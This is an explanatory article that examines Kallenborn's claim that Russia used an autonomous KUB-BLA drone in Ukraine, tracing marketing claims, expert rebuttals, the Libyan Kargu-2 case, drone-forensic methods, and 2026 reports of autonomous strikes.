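# Kallenborn's "Russia May Have Used a Killer Robot in Ukraine" and the problem of verifying weapon autonomy

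## What did Kallenborn's article claim?

In the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, photographs of a crumpled drone in Kyiv circulated on social media. According to Drone Wars' *Loitering munitions, the Ukraine war, and the drift towards ‘killer robots’* (2022), the picture reportedly came from the Podil neighbourhood and reached the messaging service Telegram on 12 March 2022. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, described the drone lying belly-up in the street with its nose crushed, rear propeller twisted and explosive charge intact. Open-source analysts, who work from public images and documents, identified it as a KUB-BLA (also written KYB or KUB), a small attack drone made by ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov. Rogoway and Payne (2022), in *Proof Of Russia Using Suicide Drones In Ukraine Emerges*,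 also reported the find on 12 March, calling it the first known evidence of such a weapon in the war.

Three days later the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article about the wreck, *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* In it, Kallenborn (2022) argued that the drone might be a killer robot because its maker says it can find and strike targets on its own. Zachary Kallenborn is an American analyst of drone swarms, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. His profile in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* lists a policy fellowship at the university and a research post at a terrorism research consortium in Maryland.

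### The terms

"Killer robot" is a popular name for an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. The Israeli Harpy fits this definition. According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), it flies to a set area, searches for radio frequencies its operators specified beforehand, and homes in on a matching signal without immediate supervision. Work on the Harpy began in the 1980s, so autonomous weapons in this sense are decades old, although the Harpy targets radars rather than people.

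The Harpy is also a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target. Many loitering munitions are not autonomous weapons. A soldier operating the American Switchblade, a smaller model that weighs about 3 kg and flies for about 15 minutes, watches its video feed and designates the target. That soldier is "in the loop" because a person selects and engages each target. A person "on the loop" supervises while the machine selects and engages targets, and can override it.

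A single weapon can allow both arrangements. The Mini Harpy, a later relative of the Harpy, carries a camera and a seeker that detects radar. Watts and Bode report that a person guides the attack when the weapon uses its camera, but that the seeker can reportedly do the targeting alone. An operator who approves a strike from the camera picture is in the loop. If the seeker picked the radar and the operator only watched, ready to call off the dive, the operator would be on the loop.

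Some software helps a weapon hit or recognize targets without making it autonomous. Terminal guidance keeps a weapon locked on a target at the end of its flight, after a person has chosen that target. The Chinese Blowfish, an uncrewed helicopter, seems to work in roughly this way. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) describes a human operator approving the attack before the helicopter tracks and engages the target. Target recognition software classifies objects in sensor images, for example as a tank or a fuel tank. Agile Condor, a computer pod for the American Reaper drone, does this and nominates possible targets, but is not itself a weapon. Target recognition makes a weapon autonomous only when the software's classification triggers the attack without a human decision in between.

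### The argument

Kallenborn began with the photographs and relied on other analysts' identification of the drone. Later evidence has supported him on this point. Watts and Bode cite images that appear to show the wreckage of several KUB-BLAs in Kyiv, and the Russian state news agency TASS later reported wide use of the drone in Ukraine. Soldiers launch it from a catapult, and it has a range of about 40 km. WIRED's story on the drone, archived in the AI Incident Database, gives it a wingspan of 1.2 metres, a top speed of 130 km/h, a flight time of 30 minutes and a 3 kg charge.

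Kallenborn wrote that, according to its manufacturer, the KUB-BLA can select and strike targets either autonomously or using coordinates that someone enters. He added that once soldiers have uploaded an image, the drone's AI offers "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". For this he cited PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, which had in turn cited Jane's International Defence Review, a trade journal. His source was apparently Kayser's December 2021 report, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots produced with PAX and which contains the same phrase.

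The description of how the drone gets its target coordinates changed between the manufacturer's text and Kallenborn's article in the Bulletin. Daily Kos' *Ukraine update* (2022) reproduces ZALA's product text, in which the coordinates "are set manually or based on an image from a target guidance payload". This describes a drone with a camera but leaves open whether a person or a program examines the image. Kayser wrote something similar in the main text of his entry, where the operator specifies the coordinates or the drone acquires them from its targeting payload. The entry's summary instead uses the phrase "automatic target recognition". Kallenborn, in his opening paragraph, described the same option with the word "autonomously".

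Kallenborn also combined Kalashnikov's statement that an operator can upload an image of the intended type of target with a report that the drone has AI software for visual identification. Kayser had reported the two separately. Together they describe a weapon that receives a picture and searches for a match. That may be how ZALA meant the system to work, but it is a fuller account of self-targeting than either statement gives alone, and Watts and Bode later found it unclear whether ZALA had ever fitted the software to this drone. Kayser had warned that some companies use "autonomy" as a marketing term and that the ten systems in his report were not necessarily autonomous weapons, though many could be configured to act as such.

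A drone that could reportedly choose targets was present, and from this Kallenborn inferred that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield". In a passage that Daily Kos quotes, he wrote that, "assuming open-source analysts are right", the event showed that autonomous weapons using AI "are here", and the technology was "proliferating fast".

The hedges "appear" and "assuming" in these sentences mostly allow for analysts having misread a photograph. The "may" in the headline has to cover more, because the headline refers to Russia *using* a killer robot, and correctly identifying the drone would not settle that. As Drone Wars observed, the article accepted that no evidence showed whether the drone in the photograph had flown in an autonomous mode.

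The headline ends with the question "Now what?", and Kallenborn had already stated a position on regulation. In 2021 he told George Mason University that he did not support a broad ban on autonomous weapons, because they are difficult to define. He still thought the risks were serious and wanted a discussion of how best to limit them. He worried most that many autonomous weapons might be combined into one large swarm, or that autonomous systems might be given control over chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He credited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with raising concerns about a real technology.

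### Presence, ability and use

A reader could take any of three claims from the headline: that the KUB-BLA was in Kyiv, that it can choose its own targets, or that the one in Kyiv did choose its own target or at least had set out to do so.

Photographs can establish that the drone was present. Whether it can choose targets autonomously depends on its sensors and software, and a manufacturer's brochure can suggest that ability but not prove it. Even perfect knowledge of the design would not show whether the drone chose its own target on a particular flight, because the KUB-BLA can also fly to coordinates that an operator enters. The Kyiv wreck provided even less evidence than most. Its charge had not exploded, so there was no struck target from which to infer whether a person or the drone had made the choice.

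The claims are easy to confuse because common definitions of an autonomous weapon differ on whether it must act without human intervention or only be able to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), writing in the same spring, defined autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, "can attack objects and people without further human intervention", and stated that some current conflicts already involved them. Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026) defines them as weapons that "select targets and apply force without human intervention", and adds that there has been no confirmed use of fully autonomous ones. The two disagree partly about the facts and partly, it seems, about the word "can". A soldier who steers such a drone by hand has still used a killer robot if ability is enough, but not if the weapon must select the target itself.

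Kallenborn himself shifted between these senses. He described a killer robot to WIRED as "artificial intelligence fused with weapons", and said of the technology that "it's being used". His description is looser than either definition, because a drone that used AI only to navigate would satisfy it even if a human chose every target. Two weeks later, Kahn reported the maker's claim that the KUB-BLA can locate targets similar to an uploaded image. But in his general account of loitering munitions with such software, the machine searches for targets and the operator still chooses whether to attack. If that account applies to the KUB-BLA, the drone has target recognition but keeps a human in the loop, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

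### The Libyan precedent

Kallenborn had faced the same problem a year earlier with a Turkish drone in Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), whose work included tracking violations of the arms embargo, reported on the previous year's fighting. The government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, had opened an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar on 27 March 2020. The weapons the Panel listed included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that can dive into a target and explode. The Panel called it, without qualification, a lethal autonomous weapons system.

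The passage that made headlines is two sentences long and ambiguous. In the first, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. Because of the "or", any particular convoy may have been attacked by an ordinary drone flown by a pilot. "Remotely engaged" also suggests that a person was in control from a distance.

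The second sentence, by contrast, is the strongest evidence for autonomous use in the whole affair. The Panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". But this describes how someone had set the weapons up, and the Panel did not describe a single attack in which a Kargu-2 found its own target. A munition flying to fixed coordinates needs no data link either, although the word "find" implies that the Panel meant something more. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out in WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) that the Panel had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously or manually at the time.

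The Panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. It wrote of "significant casualties", and a news article excerpted in the online casebook of the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) applies those words to Haftar's forces. But in the Panel's text, the words come directly after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and the rest of the sentence describes how crews operated that equipment to avoid jamming, so "casualties" most naturally refers to the Pantsirs.

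STM and the Turkish government issued denials that did not quite agree. STM's chief executive, Hakan Guleryuz, responded that autonomous technology was advancing fast "but we are not there yet", and in July 2021 the company stated that human operators controlled every mission and that the Kargu-2's autonomy extended only to navigation. The Turkish government, by contrast, granted that the drone could operate autonomously but denied that anyone had used it that way, Drone Wars reports. STM's denial is harder to accept because its earlier advertising had suggested otherwise. Watts and Bode found that newer promotional material no longer mentioned "machine learning algorithms" or "autonomous and manual modes". *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that a contractor's boasts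 about AI are often about as credible as a malign actor's denials.

Kallenborn gave a careful answer, "Quite possibly", to the headline question of *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon doing so. For him, the only real question was whether a Kargu-2 operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. He told George Mason University that nobody knew whether this had happened, "but we know the weapon can" attack people autonomously, and that verification would be difficult. The university's article nevertheless opens by describing "a drone that autonomously attacked soldiers".

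His Ukraine article again inferred possible autonomous use from a weapon's presence and reported ability, but with less evidence for that use. In Libya, a UN panel had at least asserted that the drones had been programmed to attack without a link to their operators. Nobody had said this about the drone in Podil, and Kallenborn had only the photographs and the maker's claims.

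## Could the KUB-BLA choose its own targets?

Kalashnikov unveiled the KUB-BLA in February 2019 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. The drone is a small electric aircraft with delta wings 1.2 metres across, and it can fly for half an hour. Defense News (2019) reported that the head of Rostec, Kalashnikov's parent corporation, promised at the launch that the drone would reach its target "whether the target is concealed or not". ZALA's chief designer has said it first flew in 2015, and Watts and Bode cite reports that Russian forces tried it in Syria early in 2019. It passed its state tests only in November 2021, so it was still new to the army when one came down in Podil.

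A weapon needs a sensor to choose its own targets, and published accounts disagree even about whether the KUB-BLA has a camera. Watts and Bode list an electro-optical camera. Cranny-Evans, in *Russia receives improved KUB-BLA loitering munition*, wrote after nearly two years of war that the drone probably has no camera of any kind. In that account, GPS guides the drone most of the way, and infrared sensors then find the target.

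### Two announcements

The claim that the KUB-BLA finds targets with AI seems to come from joining two announcements made six months apart. One was the launch text. In Rostec's English version, the drone delivers its charge either to coordinates set by hand or to "the image from the guidance target load". Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its ‘suicide drone’ in the MENA region* reproduces a company statement in which the coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image". The payload here is the drone's sensor package. Neither version specifies who or what picks the target out of the image, and nor does ZALA's product text. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, took the text to mean that an operator either guides the drone onto its target or gives it "a pre-inserted targeting package".

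The other announcement came on 27 August 2019, the opening day of the MAKS air show near Moscow. ZALA presented software called AIVI (Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification) in a release titled in English *New technology based on artificial intelligence AIVI* (ZALA Aero, 2019). AIVI processes video from several cameras on board a drone and, according to ZALA, recognises more than 1,000 static and moving objects at once. The company promised that a drone using it could monitor 60 times as much ground per flight. ZALA suggested uses including reconnaissance, search and rescue, and spotting fires, illegal dumps and oil spills, but did not mention the KUB-BLA. Air Recognition (2019) carried a TASS report from the show with much the same list of uses.

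WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) nevertheless quoted ZALA as claiming that the KUB-BLA features "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time", which is almost word for word how ZALA had described AIVI. WIRED also placed the drone's debut at "a Russian air show in 2019". The drone debuted in Abu Dhabi, and ZALA launched AIVI at the Russian show, so the reporter had probably confused the two products. A profile in the trade publication Army Technology, quoted by Watts and Bode, had also conflated them, describing the KUB-BLA as incorporating AIVI. The phrase that Kallenborn took from PAX, and PAX from Jane's, is close enough to ZALA's wording that it probably has the same origin, though Jane's may have had its own source.

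### The case for taking the claim seriously

ZALA made both the drone and the AIVI software, and it had two and a half years before the invasion to install the software on the drone. It had designed AIVI to work with equipment its drones already carried. ZALA Aero's *Keeping up with the times* advertised the software's "compatibility with existing platforms".

Other evidence does not involve AIVI. Kayser reported that the KUB-BLA can loiter to detect a target and then dive on it vertically, where a tank's armour is thinnest. Kalashnikov had mentioned an uploaded image, and Watts and Bode found analysts who explained that the operator would load a picture of, for example, an American Abrams tank, and the drone would search for a match. If the drone then dives without an operator's approval, it has selected its own target. This would not require modern AI. The Harpy picks out radars by matching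 radio signals, and a crude image matcher could in principle do the same with the outline of a tank, though it would probably make many more mistakes.

Whether the KUB-BLA chooses its own targets depends largely on what the uploaded picture shows. If a reconnaissance drone photographs a particular howitzer and the operator uploads that photograph, the operator has chosen the target and the software only provides terminal guidance. If the operator uploads a picture of howitzers in general and sends the KUB-BLA to look for one, the KUB-BLA makes the choice. Kayser's wording ("the intended target type") suggests a general picture, while Cranny-Evans's ("an image of the intended target") suggests a picture of a particular target. Cranny-Evans also thought that Russian forces mostly pair the KUB-BLA with reconnaissance drones, in which case somebody has usually found the target before launch.

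The drone's short endurance also limits any search. At its top speed of 130 km/h, it would need about 18 of its 30 minutes of flight time to cover its full range of 40 km.

### Allen's rebuttal

Gregory Allen, a former strategy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made the fullest case against the claim in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen was responding to WIRED's story and to the outlets that had repeated it without its caveat that nobody knew whether the drone had operated autonomously in Ukraine. He did not discuss Kallenborn's Bulletin article or the uploaded image, which Kallenborn had also relied on.

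Allen first pointed out that ZALA's Russian-language release on AIVI mentions neither the KUB-BLA nor any military application, and he described AIVI as a product line for industry and agriculture. He was right about the KUB-BLA but slightly overstated the lack of military uses, because ZALA's English text lists "aerial reconnaissance" first among AIVI's uses, and armies do that as well as civilians. Still, AIVI's all-round cameras and survey-quality pictures suit an aircraft that flies long monitoring missions much better than one that destroys itself within half an hour.

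Allen then offered an ordinary explanation for the "payload targeting image". A Rostec executive had called the KUB-BLA a "domestic analogue" of the Orbiter 1K, an Israeli loitering munition. Allen said that the Orbiter's operators watch video from the drone at a ground station and select targets in the picture. After that, the drone only keeps its lock on the target and steers toward it. Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a munition that works this way is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a heat-seeking missile such as the Stinger.

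This is probably the most natural reading of the launch text, but the analogy is looser than Allen suggested. He wrote that the two drones look nearly identical. Watts and Bode's figures give the Orbiter a wingspan of 2.9 metres, a flight time of two and a half hours and a range of 100 km, so it is much larger and longer-ranged than the KUB-BLA. The executive may have meant only that the two belong to the same class of weapon. If Cranny-Evans is right that the KUB-BLA has no camera, its operator has no video from which to choose a target, which would undermine both Allen's explanation and any suggestion that the drone uses AIVI.

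Allen also argued that suitable training data is hard to get. A neural network learns to recognise tanks from labelled pictures that closely resemble what it will see in use. A company can get such pictures far more easily from commercial customers than from an enemy army, and satellite images of tanks do not help to train software for a drone's camera. Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, described the same difficulty in The Christian Science Monitor's *War ethics*. Software trained on pictures of tanks in certain light, or in the open, may miss a tank behind vegetation.

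The shortage of data makes a reliable target recogniser unlikely but does not rule out an unreliable one. Allen himself stressed how readily Russia had attacked residential areas and hospitals. He also quoted an unnamed Russian military source who told the news agency RIA Novosti that reconnaissance and strike drones "will receive" a digital catalogue of NATO equipment to help them identify it automatically. The future tense suggests that this was still a plan in 2022.

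Finally, Allen argued that if the KUB-BLA could find targets with AI, its maker, Kalashnikov, would hardly have left this out of its marketing. The company had boasted of the drone's use in Ukraine, and in earlier years it had said openly that it wanted a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks.

### Other doubts

WIRED's own article quoted several sceptics. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who follows military technology, said that makers of loitering munitions "talk up their autonomous features". What they call autonomy, he explained, is often the weapon correcting its flight towards a target that a person has identified. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military at the think tank CNA, doubted that Russia would release a highly autonomous drone into such a chaotic battlefield. If soldiers with all their intelligence-gathering could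 not make sense of events on the ground, he asked, "then how could a drone?" Bendett's doubt is more about whether Russia would use autonomous targeting than whether the drone is capable of it, since an army may not trust a feature that its weapons have.

By late April 2022, The Christian Science Monitor was reporting a consensus among defence analysts that the claims were "more marketing hype than credible capability". Scharre told the newspaper that he saw no significant evidence of AI being used in Ukraine, and that drones able to use machine learning effectively in this way were "5 to 10 years" away.

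His estimate now looks too long. In June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* described a Russian drone that apparently uses computer vision to navigate under jamming. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, the V2U. But the V2U is little evidence of what a KUB-BLA could do in March 2022, because it is a different design, with an onboard computer powerful enough for such software, and Ukrainian intelligence was describing it three years after the wreck in Podil.

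Bode and Watts (2023) checked more systematically in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, using their catalogue of 24 such weapons. They found references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and ZALA's Lancet-3. They too traced the claim about the KUB-BLA to the AIVI announcement. According to their catalogue, the KUB-BLA is not designed to attack moving targets, so it could not have found and attacked moving vehicles on the road.

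The two researchers were less sure about the uploaded image. In the catalogue, published in April, they wrote that both ways of setting a target suggested a human in the loop. In the report, a month later, they found it unclear whether a person checks the match before the drone strikes. The later wording is safer because they had worked from brochures, press reports and social media, and they warned that they had never used these weapons or observed them in testing.

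### The Lancet and later marketing

Allen's argument from silence can be tested against how ZALA and Kalashnikov advertised a later drone. In June 2019, four months after the KUB-BLA's launch, ZALA unveiled the Lancet, another loitering munition. According to Allen, Kalashnikov called it "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". A Rostec spokesperson repeated the claim in June 2022, describing an optical system that helps the drone "independently ferret out and destroy a target". The best support for Allen's inference is that the makers were willing to advertise self-targeting, even after the controversy over Podil, but did not claim it outright for the KUB-BLA.

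The Lancet's record also suggests that such advertising proves little. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a two-person crew, including an operator who controls the drone from the ground, and a nose camera for identifying targets. Allen noted that Russian forces had used the Lancet in Syria under remote control. Watts and Bode do not rule out an autonomous mode, but they report a live video feed that lets the operator inspect a target before the strike. If a person normally steers the Lancet, which Kalashnikov advertised as autonomous, then the vaguer advertising for the KUB-BLA is even weaker evidence of autonomy.

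ZALA later made bolder claims about its reconnaissance drones. According to www1.ru's *Russian Reconnaissance Drones Learn to Evade Interceptors with New Technology* (2025), the company said in March 2025 that all its "special-purpose" drones carry onboard AI to search for and identify priority targets. In April 2026, www1.ru (2026) described the Z-16 as the *first* of ZALA's reconnaissance drones with a built-in machine-vision system. These statements are hard to reconcile, and www1.ru mostly relays what ZALA tells it, but they do show that ZALA likes to advertise onboard AI. The Z-16 is unarmed, and its target-recognition software marks possible targets and sends them to a ground station.

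The closest comparison to the KUB-BLA is the Kub-10ME, a later munition in the same family with a range of about 100 km. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Kub-10ME*, found no indication of autonomy in Kalashnikov's press release of 25 February 2026, which described electro-optical guidance. On 9 August, Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, told TASS that the munition would soon reach the front. Rozouvan (2026), in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'*, reports that the company now claims it has an "artificial intelligence (AI)-supported homing seeker". Such a seeker may do no more than stay locked on a target that an operator has chosen.

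Kalashnikov thus advertised AI in a Kub once it had AI to sell, much as Allen would have predicted. But less than six months earlier, it had issued a press release about the same munition with no hint of AI. Unless engineers added the seeker in between, this shows that the absence of a feature from one announcement is weak evidence that the weapon lacks it. Kalashnikov's silence about AI in the original KUB-BLA lasted much longer, through three years of sales and then a war in which the company was eager for publicity. In November 2023, according to Cranny-Evans, Lushnikov listed improvements under way to range, lethality and navigation. The silence was not quite complete, however, because Kalashnikov had mentioned uploading an image of a target type.

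### Capability and use

The KUB-BLA could very probably strike a target that a person had already chosen from coordinates or an image. In March 2022, it probably could not also search an area for a type of object and attack the first match without approval, but this can't be ruled out. The main evidence that it could is the uploaded image, which comes from a manufacturer with a commercial interest in the drone. It is even less likely that the drone searched for and attacked targets this way using a neural network such as AIVI.

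The KUB-BLA is less likely to have been used autonomously in Kyiv than to have an autonomous mode, because such use requires the mode, and Russian commanders might have left it off even if it existed. No public evidence indicates that any KUB-BLA in Ukraine picked its own target.

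## What can wreckage and battlefield evidence prove?

Photographs of the drone in Podil could not show whether anyone had chosen its target, even though the drone was nearly intact. Kallenborn (2025) returned to this difficulty three years after his Bulletin article, in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, an essay for the security and law website Lawfare. Autonomy "resides primarily in software", so an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely operated one, and may even be the same weapon with one setting changed. Enriching uranium, by contrast, takes cascades of centrifuges, which inspectors can look for.

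Kallenborn therefore proposed post-hoc verification, which means establishing after an attack whether a human or the weapon selected the target. This would rely largely on drone forensics, the examination of a recovered drone's hardware, software and stored data to learn how it worked and what it did. The essay draws on a journal article by Kallenborn and Plichta, in *Sherlock Drone*, which treats drone forensics as a new tool for police and national security agencies as well.

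### Why a photograph may change nothing

In a hypothetical example, 100 drones of one model crash, 20 while flying autonomously and 80 under remote control. Passers-by photograph half of each group, producing 10 pictures of drones that had been flying autonomously and 40 of drones that had been under remote control. Before seeing a picture, an analyst should put the odds that a crashed drone was flying autonomously at 20 to 80, or one to four. After seeing a picture, the odds are 10 to 40, which is still one to four.

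The new odds that the drone was autonomous equal the old odds times a ratio, the likelihood of the evidence if the drone was autonomous divided by its likelihood if the drone was not. Here both likelihoods are 50%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The photograph identifies the drone's model but doesn't help determine whether it was operating autonomously. The ratio would differ from 1 if the autonomous drones looked different, for instance because their makers had left off the control antenna.

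### Speed and numbers in flight

Kallenborn suggested that sensors might detect an autonomous weapon reacting faster than a person could. If a drone starts to attack a vehicle a fraction of a second after the vehicle comes into view, nobody approved that attack in the moment. But the observer has to time the choice of target rather than the steering, because a drone under terminal guidance also corrects its course at machine speed after a person has chosen the target. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a person chose the target, because software can be programmed to delay an attack.

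The size of an attack can also be possible evidence of autonomy, because hundreds of drones attacking together are unlikely to have an operator each. Kallenborn conceded that drones following preprogrammed GPS routes could look much the same, and that this kind of autonomy has not particularly worried arms controllers. He thought it more useful to watch whether the drones adapt to events around them. But adapting may not show that a drone chooses its own targets, since one that swerves around an interceptor may have changed only its route.

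### Radio links and chips

Kallenborn wrote that a recovered drone that seems unable to receive remote input would be "a strong piece of evidence that it operated autonomously". Such a finding would nearly rule out a person approving the target during the flight. The main exception is a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, which also needs no antenna, though investigators should then find the cable or its spool.

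However, the word "autonomously" in that sentence is too broad, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates also needs no radio link, even though a person chose its target. Suppose, again for illustration, that 50 of 100 drones are remotely controlled and carry antennas. Of the other 50, which have no antennas, 40 are flying to fixed coordinates and 10 are choosing their own targets. Finding no antenna rules out the first 50 and so doubles the chance that the drone chose its own target from 10% to 20%, but it is still four times as likely to have been flying to fixed coordinates. Finding an antenna doesn't prove human control either, since the operator may have switched the drone to an autonomous mode.

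Kallenborn was more careful about chips made for AI, accepting that finding one is not conclusive because a drone may use it for terminal guidance or to process data while a person still picks the target. For example, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet, reported that a Shahed attack drone Ukraine shot down carried both an Nvidia AI processor and a radio modem through which operators could steer it by hand from up to 150 km away.

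Kallenborn put more weight on the absence of such a chip, calling it strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities. That claim is too broad. The Harpy was homing in on radar signals long before anyone sold AI chips, and Kallenborn noted that hobbyists with basic programming skills have built autonomous paintball turrets. A missing AI chip suggests that a drone does not use a large neural network to recognise objects, but it is much weaker evidence that the drone does not choose targets in a simpler way.

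### Logs, code and orders

Recovered drones may hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Position and altitude data show where a drone flew and when it dived, but not whether a person or the software decided to attack. A fuller log could come close to answering that question. An operator's command just before the dive would show that a person made the choice. The log would instead point to the drone if it recorded the software detecting a truck and then starting the dive with no command in between.

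Code is the best evidence of what a weapon can do. If anyone had published the KUB-BLA's software, the dispute over its brochure would probably have ended quickly. An analyst can tell from the code whether recognising an object triggers an attack or only draws a box on an operator's screen. But if the code shows that autonomy is a setting, the analyst still needs a log or a saved mission file to learn whether it was on.

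Extracting the data is often the hardest part. Kallenborn warned that military drones may encrypt their memory or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack reference copies of their software, which they have for many commercial models. *Drone Forensics*, from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, adds that one-off and heavily modified drones are also difficult to examine. Kallenborn thought forensics would not be a "panacea" and would work best combined with other information.

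Some of that information could come from intercepted communications. An order to launch drones in autonomous mode would show what a commander intended, though the crew might have disobeyed or the mode might have failed. A government that holds such an intercept may also keep it secret to protect its source. Kallenborn also listed military doctrine, training, laws and public statements as sources, but conceded that these help only as far as states are open about them. They can help assess whether a claim of autonomous use is plausible, but can hardly show what a particular drone did.

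### The Ukrainian test

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who had spoken at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he described sending ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 in what he called "Terminator Mode", in which they were to find and attack whatever was in the area. The quadcopters had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

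Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called this the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine had killed a person on its own decision. The evidence is more direct than that about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because a man whose company made the drones says they were in autonomous mode, which wreckage could not easily show. His account is also somewhat more credible because he was admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid.

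But Kokhanovskyy sells drones. He wants Ukraine to relax those rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has a commercial interest in stories about how well such weapons work. Mako notes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial, so there is no second test to compare it with.

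The cause of the deaths is harder to establish than the mode the quadcopters were in. The reconnaissance flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but Chasiv Yar was one of the most heavily contested places on the front, and artillery or another unit's drones might have killed the soldiers. Footage of the same spot just before the launch, or quadcopter fragments beside the truck, would tie the damage to the test, but the published accounts mention neither. If the quadcopters did hit the soldiers and the truck, they very probably selected those targets themselves, because fixed coordinates are a poor way to hit moving people.

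Forensic evidence might even have misled investigators here. In Mako's account, the drones cut their communications link, which suggests they carried radios. A Russian investigator who picked up one of these quadcopters could have found a working antenna and mistaken the quadcopter for an ordinary piloted drone. Mako expects drones without data links to leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny.

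### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August the New York Times, relying on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who had examined the wreckage, reported that the drone had been choosing its own target. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

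The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. Ukrainians had been reporting a new version for at least several days. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian site. He called this "a bad sign", which InternetUA used as the title of its article, *Це поганий знак* (2026). The V2U already had the same combination of camera and computer. By 3 July, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) was reporting mass deployment in the region. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) describes Ukrainian units shooting some down in late June, though the article reads partly as publicity for the interceptors they used.

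These reports make it less likely that officials invented the autonomous Molniya to explain the deaths at the gas station. But they all come from the Ukrainian side, and the main evidence in Beskrestnov's post was also a missing antenna.

*NYT*, a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, lists what investigators found in July. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Their memory was not encrypted, so the Ukrainians could look at the stored terrain images and read the code.

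The number of drones is almost no evidence of autonomy, because six pilots could fly six drones. Radio silence and missing antennas make live human control very unlikely, but they fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates as well as one selecting its own target. The Jetson Orin does not prove autonomous targeting either. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, and a computer of this kind can steer by comparing the ground below with stored images. The terrain images in the Molniyas seem to have served that purpose, keeping the drones on a planned course.

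So the code is the main evidence. Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to coordinates would not need such a list. And since the drone had no link to an operator, nobody could have reviewed and approved the software's choice. Either finding alone would have an obvious explanation that doesn't involve autonomy, but together they make a fairly strong case for it.

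The evidence still does not show whether the planners marked one particular tank for the software to find or gave the drone only a location and a list of object types. The KUB-BLA's uploaded picture leaves a similar question open. Ukrainian officials describe the second arrangement, but neither Meduza nor The Insider quotes the code or mentions a log of the drone's last seconds, so readers have to rely on the officials' account.

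### What the drone chose

Even by the Ukrainian account, people decided to attack a gas station in a city, and the drone's software selected only which object there to hit. Whether the drone selected its own target depends on whether "target" means the site or the tank. It probably still counts as an autonomous weapon, because its software selected what to strike and nobody could intervene. But its choice was much narrower than that of the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, which reportedly had a whole area to search.

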